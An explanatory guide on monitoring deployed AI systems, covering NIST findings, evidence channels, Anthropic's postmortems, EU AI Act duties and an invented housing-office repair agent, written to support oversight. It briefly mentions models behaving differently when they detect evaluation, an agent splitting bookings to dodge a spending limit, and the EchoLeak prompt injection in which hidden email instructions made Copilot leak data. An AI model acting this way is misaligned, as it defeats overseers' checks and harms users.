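# Designing runtime monitoring for deployed AI systems: metrics, incident reports, operator interventions and feedback from affected people

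## What runtime monitoring of a deployed AI system involves

Runtime monitoring of an AI system means finding out, while people are using the system, whether it does its job and whom it harms. An organisation can draw on automatic error counts, corrections by its own staff, incident reports, and complaints from people the system affects. The result is often mundane, such as an engineer reversing a software change or a manager requiring approval for a task the system used to do without it.

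*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines post-deployment monitoring as any kind of measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is in "at least partial working operation". The definition covers measurements of the system and the components that interact directly with it, but excludes measurements of how many firms adopt AI or how AI affects the economy.

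Monitoring should also cover the components around the model, because hardly anyone deploys a model on its own. A deployed system includes the model, its prompts, data sources, tools, permissions and interface, the staff and procedures around it, and the people its actions affect. A sound model with an out-of-date price list will quote wrong prices, and a team that looks only at the model will not find out why.

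### How it differs from testing before release

Before release, testers choose the inputs, often know the correct answers, and can repeat a test under the same conditions. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why good test results may not carry over to deployment. An AI system can respond differently to the same input. Real users' inputs vary far more than those in any test set, and the servers and tools a deployed system depends on add further variation. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

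Monitoring avoids much of this because it uses real inputs, but it mostly lacks the right answers. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues as saying that verified labels for live cases are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A monitoring team may therefore know only that the system answered everything and that some people complained, whereas a tester can say what share of the answers was correct. Testing and monitoring also inform each other, since a failure found in use can become a test case for the next version.

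By 2008, software teams were already building automatic checks into every stage of a product's life, under the name DevOps. Machine-learning teams later adapted the practice as MLOps. Rao and colleagues judge that DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of what newer AI systems need.

### What NIST found about the state of the practice

The NIST report sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a question attached:

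- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: are its outputs of high quality, and is it transparent to the people who deal with it?
- Security: where is it open to attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it keep to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- Large-scale impacts: what wide downstream effects does it have, and does it "promote human flourishing"?

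The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap. For example, a system that wrongly turns people away could be both a functionality problem and a compliance problem.

They drafted the list after reading 23 papers, then took it to three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of more than 250 participants. Meanwhile, the reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme.

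This makes the report good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but no evidence that one monitoring method works better than another, because it tests none. Its central finding is that such tests are scarce, and it describes best practices, validated methodologies and even common terminology as "nascent". Workshop participants said that it is often unclear what to monitor and what to do about an anomaly. Remarks on human factors made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature, which the report presents as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

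### Four channels of evidence

The six categories describe what an organisation might want to know, but not how it would find out. Evidence about the system's behaviour reaches the people responsible for it through different routes, or channels, of which four are common.

Metrics are numbers that software computes from the system's own records, such as error rates or waiting times. Operator interventions are edits, overrides, interruptions, stops and workarounds by operators, the people who run, review or can stop the system in daily work. Incident reports describe particular events in which the system contributed to harm (incidents) or could have (near misses). Feedback comes from affected people, meaning anyone the system's actions affect, whether or not they use the system or know it exists.

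| Channel | What it picks up | What it tends to miss | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Shifts in anything the system already records, across all cases | Harm that nobody thought to count; faults too rare to move an average | Minutes or hours for simple counts; weeks if the true outcome emerges later |
| Operator interventions | Errors that a trained person notices in the case at hand | Every case that skips review; errors the operator does not recognise | Usually the same day |
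| Incident reports | How one particular harm came about, including causes outside the model | Events nobody recognises or wants to report; how common the fault is | Days to weeks |
| Feedback from affected people | Consequences that leave no trace in the organisation's records | People who do not know the system exists or find complaining too much trouble | Days to months |

The delays are rough orders of magnitude and will vary between organisations. The NIST material offers some support for the weak spots. One participant expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. Rao and colleagues also cite Dai and colleagues, who warn that people will not report problems if reporting is burdensome or if they do not know they can. A participant complained that incident monitoring currently depends heavily on news coverage.

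Four monitoring channels are more useful than one only to the extent that they can fail independently. If the metrics and the incident reports both rely on the same faulty log, their agreement is little evidence that either is correct.

### An invented example: the housing office

In this invented example, a housing office that looks after rented flats uses an AI agent to handle 20,000 repair requests a month. An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools as well as producing text. This one reads each request, ranks its urgency, and can book a contractor for work costing up to 500 euros. Each month, 17,000 requests go through without anyone reviewing them, and the other 3,000 go to a clerk.

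The clerks are the operators. Tenants are the most obvious affected people, but contractors are affected too, because the agent's bookings determine their working day. Contractors are also the first to see the damage, so they have information that neither the agent nor the clerk has. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The provider is the company that developed the agent and sold it to the office.

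Suppose a tenant of this invented office writes that water is dripping from the bathroom ceiling, close to the lamp. The agent ranks the request as an ordinary leak and books a plumber for the following week. The metrics record a success because the agent dealt with the request within seconds, found a contractor and stayed under the spending limit. If the request is one of the 17,000, no clerk reads it. The plumber arrives, finds wet wiring, and may or may not tell the office. The tenant might telephone on the second day, or might assume that a week is a normal wait.

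If the agent misjudged one request in a hundred, and its errors were spread evenly across all requests, it would make 200 mistakes a month, and clerks would never see 170 of them. Real errors would probably be spread less evenly, but the invented office could not learn how from its clerks alone. It could reconstruct the ceiling case afterwards only if it had kept an action record, which stores what the agent did and on what input.

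Neither organisation has all the evidence. The provider knows the model and may notice a pattern across many customers, but it cannot see the ceiling. The office can ring the tenant but cannot inspect the model.

### A real case: Anthropic in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of monitoring that fell short. Between early August and mid-September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults degraded some of the answers from Claude, the company's family of language models. The models themselves had not changed; the faults were in other parts of the deployed system.

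The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started mistakenly sending some short requests to servers being prepared for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers (load balancing), which unintentionally misrouted many more requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

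By then two other faults were active. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally made the system pick words or characters that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in code. The other fault came from a rewrite of the code that selects Claude's next word (the postmortem dates it to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another). Engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024 because they thought they had fixed its cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

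| Date (2025) | What happened | What the channels showed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Routing fault starts, at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | Some users report worse answers in early August; evaluations do not capture the problem |
| 25–26 August | Two further faults start | Symptoms differ by model and platform, and reports seem to contradict one another |
| 29 August | Load-balancing change worsens the routing fault | Negative user reports spike; engineers do not at once connect them with the change |
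| Late August | Anthropic opens an investigation | Persistent and more frequent user reports prompt it |
| 2–4 September | Engineers reverse the misconfiguration, correct the routing and withdraw the new word-selection code for one model, Haiku 3.5 | Engineers had observed the word-selection bug on Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Engineers withdraw that code for a second model, Opus 3 | User reports about Opus 3 match the known bug |
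| 16–18 September | The routing correction reaches all platforms | |

User feedback gave the first sign of the problem but produced no result for more than three weeks. Anthropic explains that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, which is plausible because a service with millions of users presumably receives complaints every day. However, the postmortem does not give the number of reports or the usual level, so an outsider cannot judge whether the problem could have been flagged earlier.

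Anthropic ordinarily relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, along with spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These did not show the decline that users described. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Averaging over all requests may also have hidden the fault. Suppose, hypothetically, that a misrouted answer scored ten points lower on a hundred-point test. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower the average by 0.08 points, which is hard to distinguish from random variation. Misrouting 16% would lower it by only 1.6 points. An evaluation that bypasses the live routing cannot detect a routing fault. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live production systems to catch faults of this kind.

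The same fault affected a much larger share of users than of messages. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is consistent with the 0.8% figure because each person sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% risk, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. In practice the errors were less evenly spread, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some people were affected far more than the average suggests.

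Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company says the controls protect users, but concedes that they kept engineers from reading the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. A user who pressed the "thumbs down" button therefore both complained and made it easier for an engineer to read the conversation.

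The account includes no operator interventions, presumably because no clerk stands between Claude and its users. Anthropic concluded that evaluations and monitoring also need a "continuous signal from users". It has developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions, and it promises better tools for tracing complaints while preserving privacy. All of this comes from the company itself, which gives no estimate of the harm to people who relied on the bad answers. Claude's users were also well placed to complain, because they had chosen the product, many of them could recognize broken code, and the feedback button was on the screen, whereas a tenant of the invented housing office may not know that an agent ranked the request.

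### The legal position in the European Union

Some of this work will become a legal duty in the European Union, whose AI Act divides it between two roles. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. (The Act's term "operator" covers both, along with importers and distributors, so it is much broader than the person running the system.) For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, some of it from deployers, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system's operation, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report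 serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026 and sets the dates. The chapter containing the high-risk rules and the deployers' duties now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in service by then have until 2 August 2030, and the Commission must publish a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. It is not obvious whether the invented housing office would fall under the high-risk rules. The European Commission places a system that only recommends who should assess an application outside the benefits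 category, because it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. An agent that decides how long a tenant waits for a repair does more than recommend an assessor, but it does not quite decide who is entitled to a repair.

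## Deciding what to monitor and writing claims that can fail

An organisation monitoring an AI system first has to choose what to measure, because measuring everything it can does not work well. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, notes that the US Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before the loss of Columbia, and that none helped to predict it. A more selective procedure is to map the deployed system, keep a register of changes to it, and then write a few claims that evidence could prove wrong.

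### Mapping the deployed system

The map lists each part of the system, from the model version to the number of staff on duty. For each part it records who controls it, who can see it working and how it could cause harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, can help check that the map is complete. It separates a task layer (the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the rules they work under) from an oversight layer, which has its own people, technology and organisation. In its example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the oversight layer includes the time staff have to review the tool's output, which is easy to leave off a map because it isn't a piece of software.

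A map of the invented housing office might look like this:

| Part | Who controls it | Who can see it working | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Provider | Provider; the office sees only results | A new version ranks leaks near wiring as less urgent |
| Prompt | Provider writes the base text, the office adds rules | Each sees its own part | A rule to keep summaries short drops the words "close to the lamp" |
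| Tenant register and price list | Office | Office | An old entry omits that a tenant depends on an electric breathing machine |
| Booking tool with its 500-euro limit | Provider builds it, the office sets the limit | Both | The agent splits one large job into two bookings |
| Routing rule that sends 3,000 requests a month to a clerk | Office | Office, for those 3,000 only | Dangerous requests end up among the other 17,000 |
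| Web form and telephone line | Office | Office and tenants | The form fails on old phones and the request never arrives |
| Clerks and their rota | Office | Office | Too few clerks, who approve without reading |
| Contractors | Contractors, under contract to the office | Contractors and tenants | Nobody turns up |
| Tenants and neighbours | Nobody | Themselves | Water reaches the flat below, whose tenant never filed a request |

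Blind spots are most likely where the party that controls a part of the system, such as the provider that controls the model version, cannot see its effects. When two parties share control, a job may go undone because each assumes the other is doing it, as in accidents Leveson describes. For example, the office might assume that the provider checks whether urgency rankings are correct, while the provider assumes that the office would complain if they were not.

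The list of harms should also cover harms from uses that nobody intended. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially where a model's abilities depend on its prompts and tools. Unintended uses can also be ordinary, such as a tenant reporting a smell of gas through the repair form because it was the first search result.

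Leveson advises against shortening the list by deleting whatever seems unlikely, because estimates of likelihood are often badly wrong. Boeing assumed that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner would fail once in 10 million flight hours, but they failed twice in the first 52,000. Leveson would ask only whether something could plausibly happen during the system's life. The resulting list is long, but not everything on it needs continuous measurement. Applying an early version of her method to a NASA management structure yielded a list of 250 risks, most of which NASA could deal with through design or advance planning. The housing office could deal with the gas report by putting the emergency number at the top of the form.

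### Evidence that faults lie outside the model

The model is one of the nine rows in the map, and recent cases suggest that this is about right. In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that it had got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints in *Fortune* on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product around the model.

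The first was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before it answers) from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much less delay at medium effort. Anthropic explained the change to users in a dialog box, but users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on 7 April.

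The second change, introduced on 26 March, was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third was a line that Anthropic added on 16 April to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic had found no decline in several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the line on 20 April.

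Anthropic says the software that runs the model was unaffected. Willison (2026), in a developer's blog note that shares Anthropic's title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, agrees that the models were not to blame. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied with when people used the tool and which features they used. Both rely on Anthropic's account, so neither confirms it independently.

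Anthropic missed the faults partly because many of its staff were using a different build from the public one. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the tool displayed the model's thinking also made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and the bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. The company was partly testing a different deployed system from the one its customers had, so a map would need separate entries for the two builds. With the effort setting, engineers had measured the loss of quality correctly but misjudged what users would accept, which they could learn only from users.

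Microsoft's records suggest that the pattern extends beyond one company. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the severe incidents, 49.8% appeared as degraded performance, 35.7% as failed deployments and only 14.5% as invalid output from a model. These are symptoms rather than causes, so they do not directly show how often the model was at fault. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to how new the generative AI services were and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of software.

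Between January 2015 and October 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received at least 266 reports of safety events involving medical devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of them, and problems within the device, mostly algorithm errors, contributed to 11%. However, 184 of the reports concerned one model of mammography machine and described faults such as an X-ray arm moving without a command, so the 82% is weak evidence about machine learning in general.

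The reports about how people used the devices are more informative. There were only 18, but patients came to harm in 10 of them (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 reports about device problems (13%). In five cases a home heart monitor displayed a normal rhythm while its owner was having a heart attack. The device could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, as its labelling stated, so measuring how accurately it classified rhythms would not have revealed a problem. One owner delayed seeking care because of the result.

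Newer work suggests caution about these counts. Cohen (2025), covering about 950 devices approved between 2010 and 2023, found the FDA's reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. The full study, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describes a blood-glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions, although many of these resulted from user error, such as using an expired test strip. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 36 devices, 5.2% of those examined, accounted for all 489 adverse events reported. Such data are not enough to determine what share of faults lies outside the model. The reports do establish that such faults happen and injure people, which is enough to justify including users and their expectations on the map.

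### Keeping a register of changes

A map goes out of date as soon as somebody edits a prompt. A change register solves this by listing every change to any part on the map. Each entry should record when the change took effect, what changed, which cases or people it affected, who approved it and why, and how to undo it. The register should include changes to staffing levels, routing rules and price lists as well as new models.

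The field that records which users a change reached is easy to neglect. Anthropic presumably had records of its three changes, since they were changes to its own software, but each one affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. With the affected group on record, an investigator can compare complaints from people who received a change with complaints from people who did not.

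Prompt changes seem especially likely to go unexplained. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects and found that developers had mentioned only 21.9% of them in the notes that accompany each software change. Some of those notes read only "Update prompts". A project's version history keeps the old and new wording, but the reason for the change is mostly lost. Commercial teams may be more careful, though they have a lot of prompt text to maintain. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analysed 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and treats their growth and revision as a software maintenance problem. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends version control for prompts, with restrictions on who may edit them. In April 2026 Anthropic went further, promising to run a broad set of tests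 on each affected model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might trade away intelligence.

Suppose that in the invented housing office the provider installs a new model version on Monday, the office shortens the agent's summaries on Wednesday, and two of its five clerks go on leave on Friday. If complaints rise the following week, there are three possible causes. Without a register, people would probably consider only the new model, because that is the change they remember. The register also shows that the office should have left more time between the changes.

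Other changes come from outside, such as the first cold week of autumn. Leveson uses the term signposts for foreseeable points when an organisation should re-examine its safeguards, and suggests deciding on the response in advance. The office could add the start of the heating season to the register ahead of time.

### What makes a claim able to fail

Once the map and register are in place, the organisation can write monitoring claims. Each claim is a statement about the running system, with a measure, a limit, an owner and an action to take if the measurement passes the limit. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses a closely similar idea. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is safe for a given use in a given environment. It also requires safety performance indicators, which test that argument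 against what happens on the road.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, tightened the definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), for which he credits Aaron Kane as co-author. A safety performance indicator consists of a measured metric and a threshold, and it belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the argument. Anything else is an ordinary performance indicator, such as the smoothness of the ride, which matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes. A camera's 1% miss rate isn't a safety indicator either until someone has worked out how many misses are acceptable given the car's other sensors.

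A reading outside an indicator's limit can show that a claim is false, but a good reading doesn't prove the claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the limit, because the indicator catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. Good readings may still justify somewhat more confidence over time. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a formula for this, but where a safety argument is qualitative, experts make that judgement in periodic reviews.

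Collisions per million kilometres is a lagging indicator, because people may already have been hurt by the time it changes. A leading indicator, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, can change before anyone is hurt. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends comparing predictions based on leading indicators with later data from lagging indicators, so that engineers can correct the leading ones.

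Leveson bases leading indicators on the assumptions designers make about how people will build, run and maintain a system. In her account, accidents often follow when those assumptions stop being true and nobody notices. Each indicator should therefore come with a stated assumption, a plan for how and when to check it, and a response if it no longer holds. Her example comes from NASA, where independent engineers had to approve exceptions to technical requirements. If approvals begin to take longer, other engineers may start working around the process, so a rising approval time is a warning even though no one has yet broken a rule.

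Leveson and Koopman disagree about how far to rely on probabilities. Koopman allows a safety case to include a budget, such as one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident doesn't falsify such a claim, so someone has to check it against the record of the whole fleet. Leveson distrusts such numbers for new technology because there is little history to base them on. A system that handles 20,000 cases a month can use both approaches. Common failures produce enough data to estimate a rate, but for rare and serious failures it is safer to monitor the assumptions that prevention depends on.

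Evidence for Leveson's approach is still thin. When Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a drinking-water plant, it produced 43 warning signs, of which 37 were new to the plant, and management adopted 14. The adoptions show that the staff found some of the signs useful, but they don't show that the signs prevented an accident.

Limits also need protection from changes made for convenience. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, the site of a catastrophic gas release in 1984, managers turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool. According to Leveson, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the early warning. The change register should therefore record any change to a limit, who made it and why.

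The response also needs a deadline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, calls for a deadline and a responsible authority for every monitored condition, since detecting a problem is of little use once it is too late to intervene safely.

### Three claims for the invented housing office

| Claim | Evidence | Owner | Action after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No home without heating waits more than 24 hours | Time of the tenant's request; contractor's arrival time and note of whether the heating was off | Repairs manager | Send an emergency contractor; route all heating requests to clerks until the cause is known |
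| The agent commits no more than 500 euros to any one repair without a clerk's approval | Contractors' invoices, grouped by flat and fault | Finance officer | Suspend the agent's booking permission for that type of work |
| A clerk opens every referred request on the working day it arrives | Clerks' case system and rota | Head of the clerks' team | Bring in more staff, or narrow what the agent may do alone |

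The heating claim could easily become one that cannot fail. Suppose the office took the requests that the agent labelled "urgent, no heating" and measured the share for which the agent had booked a visit within 24 hours. If the software automatically books a visit within 24 hours for every request with that label, the result will be 100% every month. A request about a broken boiler that the agent labels as routine isn't counted, so the result stays at 100% however many such requests the agent mislabels.

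Suppose contractors find the heating off in 400 homes in one month. The agent labelled 380 of the requests urgent, and contractors reached all of those homes in time. It labelled the other 20 routine, and those tenants waited a week. If the office counts only the requests labelled urgent, it met its target in all 380 cases. The contractors' records show that it failed in 20 of 400 homes, or 5%. Because the claim says "no home", a single failure would have been enough to disprove it.

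*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that monitoring of an AI agent must run independently of the agent "rather than rely on its own reporting". Arrival times satisfy this rule, but a contractor whose pay depends on punctuality has a reason to write down an early time. A home that no contractor visits has no arrival time, so the office should treat a missing arrival as a possible breach and telephone the tenant. It should call well before the limit, perhaps after 12 hours, because an alert at 24 hours comes too late for that household.

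The spending claim has a similar problem. The booking tool refuses any amount above 500 euros, so no single booking record can show a breach. But two 400-euro bookings for the same bathroom would both pass the tool's check and cost 800 euros in total. The office can detect this only by adding up the invoices.

The third claim is a check on an assumption, in Leveson's sense, that the clerks have time to read the requests referred to them. With 20 working days in the month, 3,000 referrals come to 150 a day, or 30 for each of five clerks. If two clerks are away, the other three have 50 each. A growing backlog would alert the office before any tenant was harmed, although clerks may open requests without reading them.

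Before adopting any claim, a team can check it by describing a specific fault and working out on paper whether that fault would change the measurement. If nobody can think of a fault that would change the measurement, the claim is not worth monitoring in that form.

### What to obtain by contract

Much of this evidence sits with other organisations. The Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026), a guide for company lawyers, warns that a vendor may substitute a new model, widen its access to customer data or switch on new features after the customer has approved the system, and that existing contracts may not require adequate notice. It adds that an investigation may depend on contractual rights to technical records and to the vendor's cooperation. The guide is professional advice and offers no data on how often vendors refuse. For the invented housing office, a contract that supports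 the map and the claims would include:

- advance notice of changes to the model, the provider's part of the prompt, the tools and the routing, with dates that the office can copy into its register;
- a version identifier on each action, so that the office can tell which system handled a request;
- export of the action records in a form the office can search, for as long as the office has to keep them;
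- help with investigations within a fixed time, including word of similar faults at other customers;
- the right to delay or reverse a change while the office investigates.

A vendor can give notice only of changes it knows it has made. Anthropic could tell its users about the lower effort setting, but it could not have warned them about the deletion bug, which it took over a week to find and confirm. For such faults, the office depends on the records and the vendor's help. The office may also need the records for the EU AI Act's logging duty, which is awkward to meet if only the vendor can export them.

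The heating claim depends on arrival times, which the contractors hold, so the office needs a data-access clause in its contracts with them as well as in its contract with the AI vendor. A small office may not have the bargaining power to get everything on the list from a large vendor. It can still submit the same set of test requests every week and compare the rankings, which would reveal some unannounced changes. It can also phone a sample of tenants to ask when the contractor came.

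## Recording each action with its tools, permissions and human review

The simplest log of an AI system stores prompts and answers, which is enough to check what a chatbot told somebody. An agent also looks things up, uses tools and acts under permissions, and the cause of a bad action often lies in one of these.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that normally reads a customer's order history before giving advice. The service that holds the histories limits how often the agent can query it, and once the agent reaches that limit, it gives generic advice. A log of only prompts and answers would show good advice on Monday and poor advice on Tuesday for much the same question, but not the failed lookup that explains the difference.

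They also examine EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft has fixed the vulnerability. The public advisories describe what happened, but they don't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised the difference and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the change log for Copilot's defences.

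Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep three kinds of information:

- activity logs, with the inputs and outputs of every component and not only of the model;
- system documentation, including versions and change logs;
- information about the tools, including their state before, during and after the agent used them.

An incident report would contain the less sensitive items, such as the exact version and a redacted log, and the organisation would keep the rest for investigators who ask. The argument relies on worked examples and analogies with fields such as aviation. The paper does not measure how many more incidents investigators can explain with these records.

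### The fields of an action record

Eight fields cover most of what an investigator would ask about an agent like the one in the hypothetical housing office. Several come from the proposal by Ezell and colleagues, but the field on human review is added here.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time and case number | When did this happen, and which other records belong to the same case? |
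| Versions of the model, prompt and data | Which system acted, and on which rules and facts? |
| Requester and authority | Who asked for this, and who gave the agent the right to do it? |
| Tool called, with arguments and result | What exactly did the agent ask the tool to do, and what came back? |
| Permission held and permission used | What could the agent have done, and what did the task need? |
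| Human review | What did the reviewer see, how long did they have, and what did they decide? |
| Effect in the world | What happened to the people concerned? |
| Reversibility | Could anyone have undone the action, how, and until when? |

The arguments of a tool call are the values the agent passes to the tool, such as a date and a price. The record should include failed calls. If the agent splits a job to get under the 500-euro limit, the first sign may be a failed call in which the booking tool refused the full amount.

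Each record needs separate entries for the access the agent had and the access it used, because an agent can have far more access than it uses. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the causes of incidents, since an attacker who takes control of the agent gains all of that access. After a few months, the office could compare the two entries across all cases and withdraw any access the agent never used.

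The review field should record what the clerk saw on screen. If a summary left out a baby mentioned in the tenant's message, a clerk who approved after reading only the summary made a different mistake from one who had read the full message, and the remedies differ. The time between opening the item and deciding on it helps distinguish a considered approval from an automatic one.

A tool confirms an action before its effect is known. "Booking confirmed" means that a calendar entry exists, but the office learns only days later, from somebody else, whether the engineer came. The record must therefore accept later additions without letting anyone overwrite earlier entries.

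*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends that when agents keep information between tasks, the organisation should record where each stored item came from, what authority it has and whether anyone can restore the earlier state. A cancelled booking is easy to restore, but a deleted tenant file may not be.

Some models also write out their reasoning before acting, and the record can include this text. It is a useful source of hypotheses because it may state a false assumption plainly. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so an investigator should check it against the tool calls.

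### A worked record: no heating and an infant

In this invented case, a tenant fills in the housing office's web form at 07:42 on 13 January. The heating has been off since the previous evening, and a four-month-old baby is in the flat. The agent ranks the request as routine and books an engineer for 20 January.

On 1 October the office had changed its urgency rules to count a heating failure in a home with an infant as an emergency. But it keeps the rules in two places, and only one had the new version. The agent read the other, where the summer rules of 2 May still let heating faults wait a week. The routing rule sends a heating request to a clerk only if the agent ranks it urgent, so no clerk saw this one.

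If an investigator has only the tenant's message and the agent's reply giving the date of the visit, there are at least four possible explanations for the delay: the model overlooked the baby, the rule was wrong, no engineer was free sooner, or a clerk approved the delay. The investigator can use the action record to distinguish between them.

| Field | What the invented record contains | What would stay unknown without it |
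|---|---|---|
| Time and case number | 13 January, 07:42; case 4417 | Which visit and which telephone calls belong to this request |
| Versions | Model version 8, prompt version 12, urgency rules of 2 May | Whether the agent worked from an old rule |
| Requester and authority | Tenant, by web form; the agent acts for the repairs manager | Whether a clerk or another system asked for the later date |
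| Tool calls | The rules lookup returned the summer rule; the booking tool offered 13 January for urgent jobs and 20 January for routine ones; the agent took the second | Whether a shortage of engineers caused the delay |
| Permission | Held: rank, book up to 500 euros, refer to a clerk. Used: rank and book | Whether the agent could have passed the case to a person |
| Human review | None; the routing rule did not select the case | Whether a clerk approved the ranking |
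| Effect | Engineer arrived on 20 January at 09:20 and found the boiler dead and the living room at 11 degrees | Whether the heating was really off when help came |
| Reversibility | The office could move the booking until 19 January | Whether anyone could still have shortened the wait |

The versions and the tool calls rule out a shortage of engineers and point to the old rule as the cause. The word "none" in the review field shows that nobody reviewed the case, whereas an empty field could equally mean that a clerk approved it and the software lost the entry. The last two fields show that the family spent seven more nights without heating and that a telephone call on any of the first six days could have brought the visit forward.

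The investigator needs the change register to find out why an old rule was still in use, because the action record does not show this. The register lists the October update and where it was meant to apply. The action record also does not prove that the old rule caused the ranking, since the agent might have ranked the request as routine under the new rule too.

No component in this case reported an error. Pan and colleagues describe the same pattern in a maintenance assistant. The assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part appears to have failed.

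The office can also search its records by version number. It could compare the 20 heating requests that the agent mislabelled in the earlier example with the 380 that it labelled correctly. If all 20 records contain the rules of 2 May and none of the 380 do, the office has very probably found the cause. If only 12 of the 20 do, a second fault is still causing errors.

### Joining the steps of one task

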